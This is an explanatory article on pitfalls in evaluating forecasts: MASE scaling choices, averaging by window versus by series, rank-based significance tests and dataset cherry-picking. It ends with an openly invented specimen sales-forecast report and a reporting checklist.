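MASE scales a forecast's errors by the naive forecast's average error on the training data. *Forecasting day-ahead electricity prices* (2020) defines a MASE below one to mean that the forecast's average error is smaller than this training-data average. The naive forecast's own MASE on the test data can be well above one.

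Ebrahim and colleagues measured an average MASE of 1.280 for the seasonal naive forecast on 1,000 monthly series from the M4 forecasting competition. This is above 1 partly because their forecasts ran 18 months ahead. For the last six months, the seasonal naive forecast had to repeat values from two years earlier, while the MASE scale compares months only one year apart. Google's TimesFM-3 had a MASE of 0.914, which is 29% below the seasonal naive score, though a reader who assumed that score was 1 might think the improvement was only 9%.

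The scale also changes with the split. Suppose the company's sales differed from those of the same month a year earlier by an average of 2 thousand units in years 2 to 5 and 3 thousand in years 6 to 9. In year 10, a model has an MAE of 2.4 and the seasonal naive forecast has an MAE of 2.75. The table shows the scores for these forecasts using scales from four stretches of training data.

| Months that set the scale | Scale | Model's MASE | Seasonal naive's MASE |
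|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 60 | 2.00 | 1.20 | 1.38 |
| 1 to 96 | 2.43 | 0.99 | 1.13 |
| 1 to 108 | 2.50 | 0.96 | 1.10 |
| 61 to 108 | 3.00 | 0.80 | 0.92 |

The model's MASE ranges from 1.20 to 0.80 although no forecast changed. The ratio of the two MAEs is 0.87 in every row.

The choice of scale can change how the methods rank when MASE is averaged over several series, but not when there is only one, because then every error is divided by the same number. Suppose method X misses by 2 units on product A and by 4 on product B, while method Y misses by 3 on each. If the scales are 2 for A and 4 for B, X has an average MASE of 1.00 and Y has 1.13. If another split gives scales of 4 and 2, X has 1.25 and Y still has 1.13, so Y ranks first.

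Software can also change the scale. Shchur and colleagues warn that different versions of pandas, a widely used data library, may infer different frequencies for the same data, and so different seasonal periods. If the company's program used a period of one month instead of twelve, it would divide by the average change from one month to the next.

No scale suits every series, as Hewamalage and colleagues point out. The company can avoid most scaling problems by reporting the MAE in units sold, along with its ratio to the seasonal naive forecast's MAE on the same targets. If it also reports MASE, it should state which months and seasonal period it used to calculate the denominator.

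### Averaging by window or by series

When a test covers many series, the winner can depend on whether each test window or each series gets equal weight, as it did in *When, Not How Much*. Using series that are mostly zeros, the researchers tested how well pretrained models rank the days of a 64-day window by the chance of any activity. They scored each ranking with average precision, which rewards putting the active days near the top, and rescaled it so that a random order scores 0 and a perfect one scores 1.

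One test on daily views of Wikipedia pages compared the models with a simple reference that needs no training. In most runs, this reference ranked earlier days above later ones. TimesFM-2.5 beat it by 0.0064 (95% interval 0.0032 to 0.0095) when every window counted equally, but lost to it by 0.0395 (0.0291 to 0.0500) when every series counted equally. Both results use the same 41,816 windows and 1,597 series.

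The researchers traced the reversal to 145 windows, about 0.35% of the total. Each begins with a run of active days, then falls to zero and stays there. A reference that always favours earlier days ranks these windows perfectly. Most belong to series with only one or two scored windows. A window that is the only one in its series has about 26 times as much weight in the average over series as in the average over windows. Without those 145 windows and five with the opposite pattern, TimesFM-2.5 trailed by 0.0021 in the average over series, and the interval included zero.

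Both averages are valid. If the company forecasts 200 products and each error costs about the same, it should weight forecasts equally. If it wants a method that will work on a typical new product, it should weight products equally. When the two averages disagree, it should report both and look for the few windows that cause the difference. Data quality may also matter, because 68% of the zeros in the web-traffic data were missing records.

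The type of average also needs care. Shchur and colleagues average error ratios across tasks with a geometric mean, so half the benchmark's error on one task offsets double its error on another. But Hewamalage and colleagues warn that a geometric mean can rank a model first for forecasting one series almost perfectly, even if the model does badly on the rest. Shchur and colleagues limit this effect by restricting each ratio to between 0.01 and 100.

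### Ranks that depend on the other entries

A method's average rank depends on which other methods are compared, and this can also distort a significance test. Benavoli, Corani and Mangili (2015), in *Should we really use post-hoc tests based on mean-ranks?*, constructed an example with 20 datasets. Method A scores 50 on the first ten and 80 on the rest, and method B does the reverse, so the two are tied. They then add three more methods, two of which beat A on all 20 datasets but beat B on only ten. On a scale where 5 is best, A's average rank becomes 2.0 and B's becomes 3.5. The standard test requires a gap of about 1.4, so it finds the tied methods significantly different.

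The problem also occurs with real methods. Benavoli and colleagues took seven classifiers and compared the same two in every group of four that included both. The test found a significant difference between the two in seven of the ten groups.

Ismail-Fawaz, Dempster and colleagues (2023), in *An Approach to Multiple Comparison Benchmark Evaluations that is Stable Under Manipulation*, showed that an evaluator could lift a method above a rival in the ranking by adding a weaker variant of that method. The variant tends to do well on the same datasets as the original, so it pushes rivals down the ranking on those datasets while rarely beating the original.

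Benavoli and colleagues recommend testing each pair of methods using only that pair's results, with a correction for the number of comparisons. But the correction depends on which other methods are included, and Ismail-Fawaz and colleagues found that changing them could change whether a difference between two methods was significant. They propose a table of every pairwise comparison that includes the size of each difference, so that adding a method leaves the existing entries unchanged.

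Two reasonable summaries of the same results can rank models differently. In fev-bench's MASE results, TiRex beat other models slightly more often than TimesFM-2.5 did (77.0% of comparisons against 76.1%), but TimesFM-2.5 reduced error slightly more relative to the seasonal naive forecast (30.2% against 30.0%). It is more accurate to list them as tied for second place than to rank one above the other, especially since the differences between neighbouring leaderboard entries are often too small for the benchmark to detect.

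### A specimen report

All the figures in this specimen are invented for illustration. Errors are in thousands of units.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Question | Which method should forecast monthly sales for the next 12 months? |
| Windows | Validation on months 73 to 96, test on months 97 to 120. The planning team wrote down both before fitting any model |
| Origins | 13, one month apart, from month 96 to month 108 |
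| Forecasts | 13 at each horizon, 156 per method, none missing |
| Estimation | All data up to each origin, with every model refitted monthly, as in normal use |
| Recursive method | One linear regression, fitted to one-month errors |
| Direct method | Twelve linear regressions, each fitted to errors at its own horizon |
| Tuning | 1, 2, 3, 6 or 12 lags for each method, chosen by MAE over all 12 horizons on the validation window. Both methods came out at 12 |
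| Benchmark | Seasonal naive forecast |
| Average | Equal weight for each horizon |
| Other methods tried | Exponential smoothing, dropped for its higher validation error |
| Other windows tried | Origin at month 108 alone: recursive 2.40, direct 2.33, seasonal naive 2.75 |

| Months ahead | Recursive MAE | Direct MAE | Seasonal naive MAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.92 | 1.92 | 3.08 |
| 2 | 2.05 | 1.98 | 2.92 |
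| 3 | 2.01 | 2.03 | 3.00 |
| 4 | 2.18 | 2.12 | 2.85 |
| 5 | 2.31 | 2.40 | 2.85 |
| 6 | 2.24 | 2.38 | 3.08 |
| 7 | 2.35 | 2.44 | 2.85 |
| 8 | 2.47 | 2.61 | 2.85 |
| 9 | 2.38 | 2.55 | 2.85 |
| 10 | 2.41 | 2.63 | 2.77 |
| 11 | 2.52 | 2.66 | 2.69 |
| 12 | 2.49 | 2.78 | 2.85 |
| Average | 2.28 | 2.38 | 2.88 |

| Comparison | Difference in average MAE | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Recursive minus direct | −0.10 | −0.40 to 0.21 |
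| Recursive minus seasonal naive | −0.61 | −1.00 to −0.22 |
| Direct minus seasonal naive | −0.51 | −1.09 to 0.07 |

The intervals come from the fixed-m test on the 13 origins. They are approximate and probably too narrow, because the forecasts overlap and the estimation window grows.

The team's conclusion could read: "Over these two years, the recursive method's error was 21% lower than the error from repeating last year's sales. The difference is 4.3 standard errors, above even the stricter threshold of 3.96 for three comparisons. We could not tell from the test whether the recursive or direct method was more accurate. We will use the recursive method because it needs one model instead of twelve, and review the choice after saving another year of forecasts."

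The recursive method is clearly better than the benchmark, but the evidence doesn't show that it is the best of the three. The direct method can't be told apart from either of the others. It did better than the recursive method from the last origin alone, and the interval includes the possibility that it is 0.2 better overall. Its measured error was also 18% lower than the benchmark's, so the evidence doesn't show that it is no better than the benchmark.

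### Judging someone else's report

Reviewers sometimes turn a checklist into a score. *A systematic review of the data, methods and environmental covariates* graded studies that map the risk of mosquito-borne disease, using EPIFORGE to give each study up to two points on each of nine criteria. It rated studies with more than 15 points "very high", so a study could get that rating with no points on one criterion.

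Equal weights suit a review of reporting quality, but some omissions in a holdout test are much more serious than others. These should lower a reader's confidence most, roughly in this order:

1. The evaluator doesn't explain how the test window influenced the choice of method, or how many candidates there were. The winner may then owe its lead to luck.
2. There is no simple benchmark on the same targets. Without one, even a precise error doesn't show that the method is useful.
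3. The number of origins is missing, or the test window is barely longer than the horizon. The result may then describe a single season.
4. The new method had more tuning, a longer history or better covariates than its rivals.
5. A pretrained model's training data may cover the test period, and nobody gives its dates.

A missing refit schedule also matters when the difference in error between the methods is small. Missing random seeds and run times make a test harder to repeat, but knowing them is less likely to reverse a large difference.

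When a paper covers several datasets, the reader should ask why the researchers chose them. Roque, Soares and colleagues (2024), in *Cherry-Picking in Time Series Forecasting*, tested 13 methods on 13 datasets and found that 77% of the methods could be ranked in the top three by choosing four favourable datasets for each. Testing on six datasets instead of three cut the risk of naming the wrong method as best by about 40%.

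### The cost, and the minimum

Computing time limits how thoroughly a team can test its forecasts. *FETS Benchmark* (2026), which compares models on energy data, uses 35 test windows as a compromise between the length of its shortest dataset and the total computing time. Shchur and colleagues offer a subset of 20 tasks that approximately reproduces the ranking from all 100. A team that trains large neural networks may be unable to refit them every month. Space in a report is also limited, and a long checklist can make the few facts that matter hard to find.

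But most items on the reporting list need no extra computation, because the evaluator already knows the dates, counts and settings. Details that don't fit on the page can go in a separate file. Shchur and colleagues' software stores the full task specification with every score, and the company's whole test fits in a table of 156 rows. If computing time is short, the evaluator can use fewer origins and say so in the report.

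The minimum is the test dates and how they were protected, the number of origins and forecasts per horizon, the refit schedule, the number of candidates tried, and each method's error next to a benchmark's. With the specimen's invented figures, it fits in a paragraph:

"We set aside months 97 to 120 before fitting any model. We then forecast from 13 monthly origins, refitting each time. The mean absolute error, averaged over horizons of 1 to 12 months, was 2.28 thousand units for the recursive regression, 2.38 for the direct regression, and 2.88 for repeating last year's sales. Each horizon has 13 overlapping forecasts. The gap between the two regressions is small enough to be due to chance. We had used months 73 to 96 to choose the lags, trying five settings per method, and dropped exponential smoothing at that stage. The forecast file lists the error at every horizon."
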